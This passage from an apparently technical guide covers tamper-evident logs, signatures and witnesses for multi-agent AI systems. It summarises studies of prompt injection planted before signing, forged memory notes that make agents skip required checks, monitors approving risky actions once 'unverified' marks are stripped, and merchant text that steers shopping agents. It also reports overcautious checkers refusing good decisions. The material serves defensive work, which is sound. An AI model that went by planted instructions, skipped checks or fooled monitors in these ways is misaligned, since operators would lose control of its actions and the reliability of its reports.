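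Both this design and Asqav's are meant for agents that add one step at a time. Rajagopalan and Rao require each request to carry the context's current sequence number, so two simultaneous tool calls would carry the same number. Asqav's draft calls for a separate identity, key and chain for each parallel line of work. Parallel work then doesn't have to queue, but an operator can withhold an entire chain, so an outside party needs a list of the chains as well as their heads.

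### Checking one entry without the whole log

A hash chain is awkward to check in part. To confirm e1 against c4, an auditor also needs the other three entries. In a log with a million entries, that could mean reading nearly the whole file, including other customers' data. A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs:

L1 = H(0 ‖ e1), and likewise L2, L3 and L4

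N12 = H(1 ‖ L1 ‖ L2)

N34 = H(1 ‖ L3 ‖ L4)

R4 = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ N34)

R4 is the root, and like the head of a chain it depends on every entry. The 0 and 1 are single bytes that distinguish entries from pairs, so nobody can pass off a pair of hashes as a log entry.

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For e3, the keeper supplies L4 and N12. The auditor hashes e3 to get L3, combines L3 with L4 to get N34, combines N12 with N34, and compares the result with R4. The auditor sees the text of e3 and two hashes, but none of the other entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 entries (2^20) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

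In 2009, Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach studied logs kept by an untrusted company. For a log of 80 million events, they estimated that proving one event was present could take 800 megabytes of data with a plain hash chain, while their hash tree needed 3 kilobytes.

A consistency proof shows that a newer log still begins with everything in an older one. Suppose the auditor saved the root when the log had three entries:

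R3 = H(1 ‖ N12 ‖ L3)

The keeper now presents R4 and supplies N12, L3 and L4. The auditor uses N12 and L3 to recompute R3, then uses all three values to recompute R4. If both match, the first three entries have not changed. If the keeper had edited e3 in the meantime, it could not find hashes that produce both roots. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, the proof contains at most 21 hashes.

Neither proof can show that something is absent. If the operator claims that it never received a second restart request, the auditor has to read the entire log to check that it contains none, and the log could still be incomplete.

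### Witnesses and split logs

The auditor needs to get the old root from somewhere the keeper cannot change it. A witness provides this by storing the log's length and latest hash. The halo-record package sends the witness only those two values, so the records stay with the operator. Another recorder, *arcaeon ledger*, has its witness store the same pair. *Agent Action Receipts* (2026) lists competing formats, including one that gives the log to an independent custodian.

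The witness must be someone the log's reader has reason to trust. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* points out that a witness run by the operator proves nothing to the operator's customers. Kuan plans to fund his project by hosting a witness, and he agreed with a forum reader who complained that the lack of a well-known host was a gap. A customer can fill that gap without outside help by saving the heads as they arrive, which is probably the easiest arrangement for two companies whose agents deal with each other directly.

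With a plain hash chain, a witness cannot tell whether a new head extends the old one without the entries. It should therefore keep every head it receives, so that an auditor can later recompute the chain and compare it with the saved heads. With a Merkle tree, the witness can require a consistency proof with each new head and reject any head that does not extend the last one.

A fixed schedule also helps. If the operator has to send a head every ten minutes, even when nothing has happened, the witness will notice when one fails to arrive. The cause may be a network fault, but an investigator will know which ten minutes to examine.

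A dishonest keeper can also maintain two logs. It might show the monitoring agent's operator a log that includes the lost orders and show its insurer one that does not. Each log has valid hashes, and each reader keeps receiving valid consistency proofs, so neither can detect the deception alone. If the keeper signs every head, the two readers can detect it by comparing the heads they received. Two signed heads for the same length with different hashes prove that the keeper lied to someone, and the keeper cannot claim that either reader forged them.

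Witnesses can do this comparison routinely. Each witness signs only one head for any given length, and readers reject heads without enough witness signatures. If q of n witnesses must sign, two conflicting heads that readers accept must share at least 2q − n signers. When two out of three must sign, one dishonest witness could be enough for a split. When three out of four must sign, at least two witnesses would have to cheat, but readers can't accept new heads while two witnesses are offline.

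Certificate Transparency, published as a standard in 2013, brought inclusion and consistency proofs into everyday use. It keeps public logs of the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can spot one issued without permission. Most agent logs cannot be public, so their operators have to arrange for witnesses.

### Records held by both sides

A witness cannot reveal an action that the log's keeper never recorded. The best remedy is for the other party to the exchange to keep its own record. PeerReview, which Andreas Haeberlen, Petr Kouznetsov and Peter Druschel published in 2007, applies this to networks of computers. Each machine keeps a hash-chained log of every message it sends or receives. It sends its signed latest hash with each message, and the receiver returns a signed acknowledgement. If the recovery agent acknowledges a request that is later missing from its log,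 the monitoring agent's operator can produce the acknowledgement.

A receiver could also act on a request and refuse to acknowledge it. The sender's signed copy does not prove that the request arrived. If a machine keeps failing to answer, PeerReview marks it only as suspect, because a broken connection would look the same.

PeerReview goes further by having other machines replay a machine's log through a reference copy of its software to check whether the machine behaved correctly. Replay works poorly for language models because the same input can produce different outputs. A builder could still replay the runtime's ordinary code, using the recorded model outputs as inputs.

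Asqav's draft includes a simple form of two-sided record. The recovery agent's signed entry contains a hash of the monitoring agent's entire signed entry. If the monitoring agent's operator later truncates its log to remove that entry, the hash is evidence that the entry existed. An auditor can also use the hash to detect whether a gateway altered the request in transit, which can't be detected by checking that each agent's chain is valid on its own. This comparison requires the monitoring agent's original entry, so if that entry is lost, the auditor can't tell whether the request was altered.

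*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies two-sided records to bills for language model use. Its system, TokenProv, covers the user's agent software, a broker that chooses a model provider, and the provider. At each handoff, the sender signs the record, the receiver signs both the record and the sender's signature, and both keep a copy. An auditor then matches every call that the provider accepted with exactly one receipt on the bill. If the broker bills one call twice and leaves another out, the auditor detects this from the provider's copy of the missing handoff.

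In the tests of TokenProv, attackers could re-sign the records of the parties they controlled and adjust their fraud after each rejection. A log that only signed individual records accepted the first fraudulent version in all 100 attempts. TokenProv rejected all 1,600 versions, as did a simpler system that checked the handoffs and matched calls to receipts. This suggests that most of the protection came from comparing the two sides' records, which a builder can do with ordinary signatures. But the tests kept the independently held handoffs out of the attackers' reach, and a real deployment would need to do the same.

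For a request with eight model calls, TokenProv added only 54 to 66 milliseconds to the user's wait and about 140 kilobytes of stored evidence.

Two-sided records fail if both sides omit the same call. Du and colleagues also tested this kind of collusion. The auditor rejected all 500 attempts in which the broker and the provider colluded but the agent software had kept its own record of the handoff. It accepted all 500 when the agent software and the broker hid a call together, and all 500 when all three parties gave the same false account.

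At the shop, the monitoring and recovery agents might both leave a second restart out of their logs, perhaps because the same operator runs both and wants to hide it. The logs would then agree, so an investigator would need evidence that neither agent's operator controls, such as the hosting company's measurements or a customer's failed order. The shop can also prepare for this by having a different company run a gateway that records each restart command before forwarding it, and by setting the database to accept restart commands only through that gateway.

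### Deleting content while keeping the proofs

Customers' details are a poor fit for a log that nobody can change undetected, because the operator may later have to delete them. Storing hashes of the details instead gives limited protection, because someone can guess a short value and check it against the hash, just as they can with the wording of a restart request. A six-digit order number has only a million possibilities, and a desktop computer can test them all in about a tenth of a second.

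One solution is to add a salt, a random value that the runtime creates for each item. The log then stores H(salt ‖ value). A secret 128-bit salt makes guessing the value infeasible. The salt has to stay out of the log, because anyone who knows the salt can include it in each guess. The operator keeps the salt with the content and gives both to an auditor who needs to check that entry. Salts for a million items take up 16 megabytes.

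Another option is a keyed hash, such as HMAC with a key that the operator keeps secret. It is simpler to manage, but if every entry uses the same key, equal values produce equal tags. A reader could then follow one customer through the log without knowing the customer's name, and an auditor who received the key could guess values in every other entry. Destroying the key makes all the tags unreadable at once, so individual salts are better when single customers may ask for deletion.

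Asqav's draft uses HMAC for guessable content and forbids plain hashes of details such as host names and locations. Gomes Marques also requires verifiers to report records with HMACs separately, as `verified_keyed`. This label means that the signature, chain and timestamp passed verification, but an outsider without the secret key cannot confirm what content the hash refers to.

The operator can delete a customer's messages without breaking the log if a restricted store holds the full messages and their salts, and the log holds only times, agent names, salted hashes and signatures. When a customer asks for deletion, the operator deletes the content and its salt but leaves the log entry unchanged. The chain and the Merkle proofs still work because the runtime computed them from the salted hash.

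If the monitoring agent's runtime signs the full text of the original request, nobody can check that signature once the text is gone. The runtime should instead sign the salted hash along with the other fields, and send the text and salt beside them. The recovery agent's runtime then has to check the hash as well as the signature, as with a Content-Digest header.

After a deletion, an auditor can still confirm that the monitoring agent sent the recovery agent a request at 02:14, but not what it asked for. A dishonest operator could use deletion as an excuse to destroy evidence. Each deletion should therefore get its own log entry with the reason and the name of the person who approved it, and the operator should suspend deletions that affect an open investigation. Copies also remain with the recipient and in backups, and the operator has to have those deleted separately.

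Personal details can also get into the log by accident. The halo-record package hashes the inputs to each action and keeps a redacted summary. Help Net Security reports that the redaction works by matching common patterns of secrets and personal data. It could easily miss a customer's name in an ordinary sentence. Once the name is in a chained entry, the operator cannot remove it without breaking the chain from that point on.

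## Testing what signing changes when agents hand over work

Hashes and signatures can show whether someone changed a request or a log. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen and colleagues tested whether signing also stops agents from making bad decisions, and they separated the effect of the signature from the effect of checking the final decision. Signing defeated every attempt to alter a message between agents, but it did so by making the system refuse to act. It gave no protection when the attacker's text was in the request before the code signed anything.

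### Forty-eight requests with known answers

In the experiment, an orchestrator reads the user's request and writes a handoff for three other agents. Two workers each propose values for their own settings, and a merger combines the proposals into a final decision. Only the orchestrator sees the original request. If it leaves out a requirement, or somebody changes one in transit, the other agents can't check the handoff against the original.

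The 48 tasks are synthetic and imitate decisions about IT access, finance approvals and new suppliers. In one, the agents decide whether to switch on administrator access, a security review and a supplier's remote connection. Administrator access requires the review, and the remote connection must be off whenever the review is on. The request also says the team would like both administrator access and the remote connection, so an agent that doesn't receive the rule about the remote connection will tend to switch it on. Every setting in the tasks has only a few possible values, so code can determine exactly whether a decision obeys the request.

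Chen and colleagues count unsafe commits, in which the system carries out a decision that breaks at least one of the user's requirements, and conformant commits, in which the decision meets all of them. The remaining runs end in a refusal or a technical failure. Both counts matter, because a system that refuses everything never makes an unsafe commit.

The orchestrator writes its handoff as free text, as structured JSON or as a requirement manifest. Each item in a manifest quotes a sentence from the request and gives a rule that code can evaluate, such as "if the review is 1, the remote connection is 0". The model writes the items, then ordinary code drops any whose quotation does not appear in the request, puts the list into canonical form and, in the signed version, adds a tag. When the manifest arrives, code checks the tag and refuses to continue if it is wrong. After the merger decides,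 code tests the decision against every rule. If a rule fails, the merger gets one more attempt before the system refuses.

Three of the attacks target a single requirement. In the tampering attack, a relay between the agents rewrites the requirement, for example by changing "must be 0" to advice. In another, a worker receives a false notice that the user has revised the requirement, which appears to come from a policy service. In the third, the merger receives a note that describes the requirement as advisory. The table shows how often runs with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, ended in an unsafe commit.

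| Handoff | Who checks the decision | No attacker | Tampering in transit | False notice to a worker | Note to the merger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | Nobody | 62.5% | 91.7% | 75.0% | 60.4% |
| Structured | Nobody | 56.2% | 91.7% | 64.6% | 52.1% |
| Structured | A model | 18.8% | 52.1% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Unsigned manifest | Code | 14.6% | 79.2% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
| Signed manifest | Code | 14.6% | 0% | 14.6% | 12.5% |
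| Signed manifest with the correct requirements | Code | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

### Tampering becomes a refusal

With unsigned manifests, tampering led to an unsafe commit in 79.2% of runs, even though code checked every decision. The relay had replaced the rule as well as the sentence, so the code enforced the attacker's rule. With signed manifests, the rate was zero. Chen and colleagues treat this result as a sanity check, since changing any byte makes the tag fail.

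The signed system refused to act in 47 of the 48 tampered runs (97.9%), and in the remaining run the orchestrator produced no usable manifest. It completed no tasks correctly. Structured handoffs completed 8.3% correctly and resulted in unsafe commits in 91.7%.

A refusal that a person can resolve is clearly better than a wrong decision about access rights or payments, but refusing to restart the shop's database leaves the site down. An attacker who can alter the restart request could usually delete it too, so signing does not create a new way to cause an outage. If the signature check fails, the recovery agent's runtime can request a fresh copy, which the system in the experiment could not do. The runtime should use a different connection for this if it has one, and alert a person if the second copy also fails the check.

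In the original runs, the experiment's own code created and checked every tag with a single HMAC key rather than digital signatures. Chen and colleagues later gave each run's orchestrator its own Ed25519 key, re-signed the 832 stored manifests and repeated the checks without calling any model. Every verdict was the same, including the rejection of all 171 tampered manifests. The checks also rejected all 600 signatures made with another agent's key. Switching to signatures therefore does not change the safety results, but it lets an outside auditor check who signed. Only the orchestrator signs in this design, so the workers' proposals reach the merger unsigned. A builder who needs to attribute those proposals would have to add keys for the workers.

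### What the signature adds and what the check adds

Across the three attacks, 100 of 144 runs with structured handoffs ended in an unsafe commit (69.4%), compared with 51 of 144 with unsigned manifests and 13 of 144 with signed manifests (9.0%). The manifest and its code checks therefore account for 49 of the 87 unsafe commits prevented, and signing accounts for the other 38, all in the tampering runs. Signed and unsigned manifests did equally well against the false notice and the note to the merger because those attacks don't alter the manifest.

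The checks mostly help by stopping bad decisions and rarely lead to better ones. When there was no attacker, structured handoffs and signed manifests each completed 43.8% of tasks correctly. The signed system refused in another 39.6% of runs, where the unchecked system would often have gone ahead and broken a rule.

Chen and colleagues also had a model check the same decisions as the code, but did not act on its verdicts. Under the false notice and the note to the merger, 61 first decisions broke a requirement. The code caught 48 of them (78.7%) and the model 36 (59.0%). The model also objected to good decisions about 43 percentage points more often than the code, although that comparison rests on only 28 decisions. The code check takes microseconds. Letting a model decide instead raised token use by about half compared with an unchecked structured handoff.

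In the table, the unsafe commit rate under tampering was 52.1% with the model's checks and 79.2% with code using an unsigned manifest. Both received the forged requirement. The code applied it exactly, while the model flagged so many decisions of every kind that it probably stopped some unsafe ones by chance.

The code missed 13 of the 61 bad decisions because it can enforce only the requirements listed in the manifest. When the researchers supplied manifests with the correct requirements, there were no unsafe commits in any condition, and correct completions without an attacker rose from 43.8% to 60.4%. Qwen3-8B's most common mistake was listing a preference as a requirement. In the runs without an attacker, it did this in 54 of the 139 items that passed the code's filter. This mistake can cause a needless refusal, while a missing requirement lets a bad decision through.

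### Models that rarely lose a requirement

Two other small models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-4-12b, had less to gain from manifests. Chen and colleagues ran each on 36 of the tasks. As before, signing stopped tampering, which had caused unsafe commits in 50.0% and 91.7% of runs with unsigned manifests, respectively. But without an attacker, both models did slightly worse with signed manifests than with plain structured handoffs.

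| Without an attacker | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe commits, structured handoff | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| Unsafe commits, signed manifest | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Correct completions, structured handoff | 97.2% | 91.7% |
| Correct completions, signed manifest | 63.9% | 77.8% |

The increase in unsafe commits is only three runs per model, and Chen and colleagues did not test it statistically. For gpt-oss-20b, they attribute it to the code enforcing requirements that the orchestrator had recorded incorrectly. The loss of correct completions is harder to dismiss. In eight of the 36 tasks, gpt-oss-20b produced no usable manifest, three times because the parser did not recognise the output format. A better parser would recover some of those.

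A builder whose model seldom loses a requirement might therefore do better to sign an ordinary structured handoff. The signature would still expose tampering, and the handoff would not depend on the model's ability to write rules. Chen and colleagues did not test that combination, so this is a guess, but it would be easy to try.

Longer chains give agents more chances to weaken a requirement by accident. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied handoffs in which a reviewer had correctly found that an action needed approval first. With no attacker present, summarising the finding over several steps weakened it in 97.2% of cases, and the last agent then took the forbidden action in 31.9%. Handoffs that left the problem for someone else weakened fewer findings (76.7%) but led to more forbidden actions (60.8%). The handoffs often still mentioned the missing approval,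 but only as a formality.

Restoring the full requirement to the weakened handoffs cut forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. This supports copying a requirement word for word at each step, as a manifest does. A signature then prevents a helpful relay from shortening it. Chen and colleagues tested a relay that had to cut handoffs to 120 words, and the signed system rejected only 2.1% of what the relay passed on. But they had told the relay to keep the format, and a more aggressive summariser would cause more refusals.

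### One line before signing

The attacks described so far happen after the orchestrator has written its handoff. Chen and colleagues then added one line to the text that the orchestrator reads first. Depending on the template, the line withdrew the target requirement, rewrote it or told the orchestrator to leave it out.

| Signed manifests | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b | gemma-4-12b |
|---|---|---|---|
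| Unsafe commits, no attacker | 14.6% | 11.1% | 16.7% |
| Unsafe commits, one planted line | 37.5% | 63.9% | 97.2% |

Every signature was still valid, because nobody changed the manifest after the code signed it. In all 76 unsafe commits across the three models, the manifest was already corrupt by then. The model had read the planted line and written a manifest in which the requirement was missing or wrong. The code compared the manifest's quotations with the request as it had arrived, which already included the attacker's line, so even a quotation from that line would pass. Per-agent keys made no difference here either.

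An auditor who had only the signed manifest would see a well-formed list of requirements from the right agent. The auditor would need the original request to find the fault, and would need to know which parts of it the user wrote. The request is therefore worth logging with the source of each part labeled, and the manifest should include the request's hash.

These figures come from three small models, one arrangement of agents, and requirements that fit into a short formula. Chen and colleagues tested one commercial model, OpenAI's low-cost GPT-5.6-luna, on 12 tasks. With signed manifests, the planted line raised that model's unsafe commits from one to nine. Chen and colleagues did not test any flagship model, and stronger models may be misled by a crude line less often.

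### Checks before signing

Chen and colleagues propose a set of checks that code should run after the model writes the manifest and before anything gets signed. They built six of the eight clauses in the proposal:

- Each item must quote a sentence that is really in the request.
- The quotation must come from the user's own text, not from forwarded or retrieved material.
- An item counts as a requirement only if its sentence contains a word such as "must" or "never".
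- Every sentence in the request with such a word must have a matching item, unless the text marks it as withdrawn or advisory.
- An exception or condition must stay attached to the rule it modifies.
- If any check fails, the code refuses to sign and reports which one.

Chen and colleagues did not test the remaining two clauses, which call for a person to confirm requirements that could have irreversible effects and for a record that lets somebody else repeat the checks.

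The six checks blocked all 76 unsafe commits that followed a planted line, and the search for unmatched "must" sentences caught every one. Labeling the user's own text did not change any result, which is convenient for builders who cannot reliably separate it from other text.

The checks also refused 45.8% of ordinary requests with Qwen3-8B, and 11.1% and 22.2% with the other two models. Those rates overstate the harm, because most of the refused requests would not have succeeded anyway. Of the 22 requests refused with Qwen3-8B, seven would have ended in an unsafe commit, 11 had already failed or ended in a refusal, and four would have been completed correctly. Correct completions fell from 43.8% to 35.4% for Qwen3-8B and from 63.9% to 61.1% for gpt-oss-20b, and stayed at 77.8% for gemma-4-12b.

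The perfect blocking rate is weak evidence that the checks would stop a real attacker. Chen and colleagues took part of the checks' word list from the attack templates, and they call the result a best case. An attacker could avoid the listed words. The checks would also miss a case where the model quoted the right sentence but attached a rule with a different number, if that number was an allowed value. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark whose attacks adapt to the defence, one injection detector blocked every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but 28.0% of attacks succeeded once they adapted.

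### Sending a message by several routes

A system that signs messages can detect tampering but has to get the original message from somewhere else. *MIRROR* (Lun, Kolte and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that recovers the original without keys, meant for agents that communicate through other companies' gateways.

The sender transmits the same message over several routes, such as different gateways or network paths. With five routes, three carry the full message and its hash, and two carry only the hash. The receiver accepts a message only if more than half of the routes deliver the same hash. An attacker who controls two routes can change the message there and compute a matching hash, but the other three still deliver the original hash. The receiver then takes the original message from a route the attacker doesn't control and continues.

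In a test with the MetaGPT framework and Gemini 2.5 Pro, tampering succeeded on 90% of tasks from one programming benchmark and 100% of those from another. With five routes, tampering never succeeded while the attacker controlled fewer than half. On another framework, the success rate reached 100% once the attacker controlled three. Lun and colleagues point out that both results follow from the voting rule. A model that judged every message also stopped most attacks, but it used 35 times as many tokens and, in some tests, blocked up to 44.2% of harmless outputs.

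The difficult part is finding routes that fail independently. Five routes through one provider give no protection against that provider. Splitting them two, two and one among three providers protects against any single provider, unless two of them secretly rent the same equipment. The experiments ran all the routes over one shared system, so they tested the voting but not whether the routes fail independently. A slow route also loses its vote, which reduces the number of attacked routes the vote can tolerate.

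This design has a serious gap as an audit trail because anyone can compute the hash. The receiver's record of the vote therefore proves nothing to an outsider unless the companies that run the routes also keep logs. Lun and colleagues recommend signatures wherever keys are available. Signing also works well with sending the message over several routes. The receiver can use any copy with a valid signature, so only one route has to be honest, rather than the majority that an unsigned message needs.

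### Signing in a larger group of agents

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested signing together with three other defences in a group of six agents that analysed financial documents. They used 14 types of attack with 50 texts each, and three models from 2024. The attacker could plant text but did not control any agent directly. Each percentage is the share of attempts that made an agent act outside its role, using the worst result among the three models.

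| Where the attack enters | Instructions in the prompt only | With signed messages | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

The first two rows agree with the other evidence. Signing messages had no effect on attacks in text that arrived through users or tools, and tool results were the most dangerous route. Filtering text at the boundaries between agents cut those attacks from 43% to 9.5%. Limiting each agent to the tools needed for its role stopped every observed attempt to use a forbidden tool.

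The fall from 31% to 2.8% is harder to accept. Paul and Nandy attribute it to the fact that a signature cannot be forged through planted instructions, but a manipulated agent's own runtime would normally sign the harmful message. Each message also carried a record of its origin and earlier contributors. This may have helped the receiver reject some harmful messages, but the tests do not separate the record's effect from the signature's.

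The figures are also puzzling. Signing was supposed to stop three of the four attacks between agents. The fourth, which floods the receiver with text until the receiver's instructions drop out of the context window, worked 28% of the time. If signing had stopped the other three completely and left that one alone, the average would be 7%. Paul and Nandy report that the overall result fell from 31.2% to 4.2% with all four defences, but this also doesn't match its parts, since the four categories average about 3.2%. The direction of the results is plausible, but the exact figures are not reliable enough for a builder to plan around.

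The three designs also differ in what happens after tampering and in the evidence they leave.

| | Chen and colleagues | Lun and colleagues | Paul and Nandy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What protects the message | A signature on the list of requirements | A majority among five routes | A signature and a record of origin on every message |
| What happens after tampering | The system refuses to act | The receiver recovers the original | The receiver quarantines a message without a valid signature |
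| What an auditor can check later | Which requirements the orchestrator signed | Nothing, unless the routes keep logs | Which agent signed each message |

### A test plan

A builder can run a smaller version of these experiments on a copy of the real system whose tools record actions instead of performing them.

1. **Set a baseline.** Collect past requests for which somebody knows the right outcome. Run them with unsigned handoffs, then with the decision check added, then with signing as well. Count correct actions, harmful actions and refusals separately each time.
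2. **Tamper after signing.** Change the content or the recipient, remove the signature, sign with another agent's key, and replay an old request. The runtime should reject every one of these, so a single acceptance is a fault to fix and not a rate to report.
3. **Plant text before signing.** Put instructions into server logs, support tickets and forwarded emails. Expect the signatures to be valid, and count how often the harmful request gets carried out. Include signed requests that state something false, such as that a backup has finished. Ghosh (2026), in *PCM*, found that a receiver that checked only signatures accepted 643 of 712 false claims.
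4. **Let the testers adapt.** Give them the design and let them revise each failed attempt. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, drew the same lesson from its own tests of hijacked agents. Testers who did not build the defence are likely to find more.
5. **Shorten the handoffs.** Have a relay summarise them with no attacker present, and check whether each "must" reaches the last agent intact.
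6. **Follow up the refusals.** Measure how long the work stays stopped and whether a fresh copy gets through. Then give the log to someone who did not run the test and ask them to identify the altered message and the point where it changed.

The number of runs limits what a test with no harmful actions can show. If n independent attempts produce none, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Forty-eight clean runs are compatible with a harmful action in one attempt out of 16, and lowering that limit to one in 100 takes about 300 clean runs. An attacker who can keep trying can exploit even a rate of one in 100, so for an action such as deleting a database, the builder should also limit what a signed request can do.

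## What a valid signature leaves open

The line that Chen and colleagues planted caused harm before any code had signed anything, and a line planted in the shop's server logs can do the same. Neelou and colleagues use such an attack as their example for agents that work together. An attacker puts an instruction into a log file, and the agent that reads the log passes the instruction on to other agents, which could cause a company-wide ransomware incident. Integrity hashes help here only with the investigation afterwards. The other four controls in A2AS are meant to prevent the attack, through measures such as human review of critical tasks.

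### A restart at noon

Suppose it is noon on a Friday, the shop is busy and the orders database is healthy. The server logs record whatever visitors type into the search box, and an attacker has used the box to plant a line in the logs. The line causes the monitoring agent's model to misdiagnose the database as locked up, and the agent sends a restart request. The restart takes the shop offline for a minute and loses the orders that the database had not yet saved.

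| Check | Result for Friday's request |
|---|---|
| Signature | Valid. The monitoring agent's runtime signed exactly what its model wrote. |
| Key | Registered to the monitoring agent and still current. Nobody has stolen it. |
| Time and nonce | The request is four seconds old and the nonce is new. |
| Permission | The policy allows two restarts of this database an hour, and this is the first. |
| Lineage | Every link leads back to the day engineer's signed instruction to keep the site running. |
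| Attestation | The approved runtime had loaded the approved policy. |
| Log | Both agents recorded the request, and the witness holds a matching hash. |

Narrowing the permissions at each step kept the payments database out of reach, but the attacker needed only a permission that the monitoring agent legitimately had. None of these checks tests the database itself. If the recovery agent's runtime had first tried to connect, it would have found the database responding normally and could have refused the request. A planted line that described a subtler fault, such as slow writes, would require a better test.

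The trail still lets investigators rule out a stolen key, a message altered in transit and a recovery agent that acted without being asked. They also know which agent to examine and which few minutes matter. If the monitoring agent's runtime saved the text its model had read, with the source of each part, they can find the planted line and trace it to the search box. The signed request does not contain that text, so without the saved copy they may never learn why the agent made the request.

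Signatures also help contain an instruction that spreads between agents. Each agent signs the message it uses to pass the instruction on, so the operator can see from the log which agents received it and stop them.

### Reports of steps that never happened

An authorised agent can also do harm by reporting something false. The recovery agent may have to wait for a backup to finish before it restarts anything, and another agent may wrongly report that it has finished. Ghosh's receiver, which checked only signatures, accepted most such claims.

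Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, studied a version of this problem inside an agent's own memory. The attacker controls a plug-in that is allowed to write to the memory, and adds notes implying that the agent has already done a required check. The agent mistakes these notes for its own and skips the check. Signing each note does not help, because the plug-in is an authorised writer and its notes carry valid signatures. The three test tasks, each requiring a prior check, were adding a medical record, answering a question and completing a purchase.

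An earlier defence, SENTINEL, scans for suspicious wording. Crude forgeries worked in all 540 attempts across three models without it, and never worked with it. Rahman and Kim then reworded the forgeries to avoid the phrases SENTINEL scans for. The reworded forgeries succeeded in 722 of 900 attempts without the defence and 730 of 900 with it. SENTINEL also blocked between a third and a half of legitimate operations.

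Their own defence ignores the wording. The part of the runtime that carries out actions keeps a separate ledger, and adds an entry only when a check really runs:

m_i = HMAC_k( a_i ‖ x_i ‖ s_i ‖ p_i )

Here a_i is the action, x_i is what the agent performed it on, s_i is the step number, p_i is the previous entry's tag, and k is a key that only the runtime holds. When the model is about to skip a check, code verifies the chain and looks for an entry with the same action and subject. If it finds none, it runs the check. No forgery of either kind succeeded against this defence, and it never blocked a skip that a real entry supported. Deleting entries would gain the attacker little, since the agent would repeat the check.

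A ledger entry has no field for an action's result, and the published rule sets no limit on the entry's age, so a failed backup or last week's backup would seem to satisfy it. A result field and an age limit are easy to add. The defence protects only the decisions that somebody has connected to it, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge.

For an outside auditor, the larger problem is that the operator could invent an entry, because the agent's own runtime writes the ledger using a shared-key tag. A receipt signed by the tool that did the work is better evidence. The backup system would sign the request hash, database name, result and time with a key the agents' operator does not hold. The receipt would still show only what the backup system reported, so someone has to restore a backup now and then to find out whether it works.

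### Claims that gain standing

A claim can also lose a warning as agents pass it on. Suppose the monitoring agent writes that the engineer has approved a restart, and marks this as unverified. A summarising agent then shortens the note to "restart approved". Neither agent has lied or inserted an instruction, and each agent's signature on its own version is valid.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measured what this does to a monitor, a model that approves or refuses other agents' actions. Hu tested the monitors on 40 risky actions that would be acceptable only with real authorisation, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard. Hu kept the action and the claim of authorisation the same and changed only the note's information about verification. The table shows average approval for five of the 11 monitors.

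| Monitor | No claim | Claim marked unverified | Mark removed | Claim marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% | 100% |

When the mark was removed, these monitors treated the bare claim almost exactly like a verified one. Qwen2.5-3B did so even with the mark, so the mark would have given no protection to a builder who relied on it.

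Ordinary processing often removes the mark. Five models that compressed notes for an agent's memory lost the mark's meaning in 36% to 90% of cases, while summarisers lost it in 10% to 13%. Hu then tested a full chain of a summariser, a memory compressor and a monitor. Depending on the monitor, approval of risky actions rose from 5% or less with the mark in place to between 57% and 81% after the chain had processed the notes. The intact mark also led the same monitors to reject 47% to 100% of safe requests, whereas they rejected none after the processing.

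Losing the mark is probably only part of the explanation. With a better summariser, the wording about verification survived 98% of the time instead of 59%, yet the monitors still approved 43% to 48% of risky actions. Hu notes that the chain also changes the length and assertiveness of the text. Instructing monitors to reject unverified authorisation was not a reliable fix either, because some models stayed vulnerable and others refused legitimate requests.

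Hu recommends attaching the verification status to the claim as structured data. In the shop, the runtime could copy the status from message to message in a separate signed field, and only code that had checked the evidence could change it to "verified". The recovery agent's runtime can also ignore any claim that an engineer approved something unless the message includes the engineer's signed grant. If the log keeps the text before and after each summary, an investigator can find the agent that dropped the warning.

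### Valid payments for the wrong purchase

Shopping agents face the same difficulty with money at stake. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google published in 2025, uses signed authorisations called mandates. In version 0.2, from April 2026, a Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the user authorised a purchase, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment side that the user authorised the payment. The merchant first signs the final checkout, C. Both mandates then include its hash:

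checkout_hash = transaction_id = H(C)

Neither mandate therefore matches any other checkout. If the user is present, they approve both mandates on a trusted screen, and the merchant and the payment processor return receipts. If the user will be away, they approve open mandates in advance. These contain the agent's public key and limits such as a maximum price or a list of permitted sellers. The agent later signs closed mandates for a particular purchase, and the companies that receive them check that the purchase is within the limits.

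This arrangement is good evidence of what somebody authorised, but *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) points out that AP2's cryptographic checks on the mandates do not guarantee that the information behind them is trustworthy. The protocol's designers accept this. In their security document, they call preventing prompt injection infeasible and rely on the limits in the mandates to contain the damage.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, tested how much a merchant can achieve through product descriptions alone. They used AP2's unmodified sample system with small Gemini models. One attack got the agent to fetch another user's payment details in 90% of attempts. In 56% of attempts, a second attack produced a cart that did not match what the agent had displayed. The third used only a false statement about stock or about which product had replaced which,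 with no instructions to the agent, and the agent chose a more expensive product in 73.3% of attempts.

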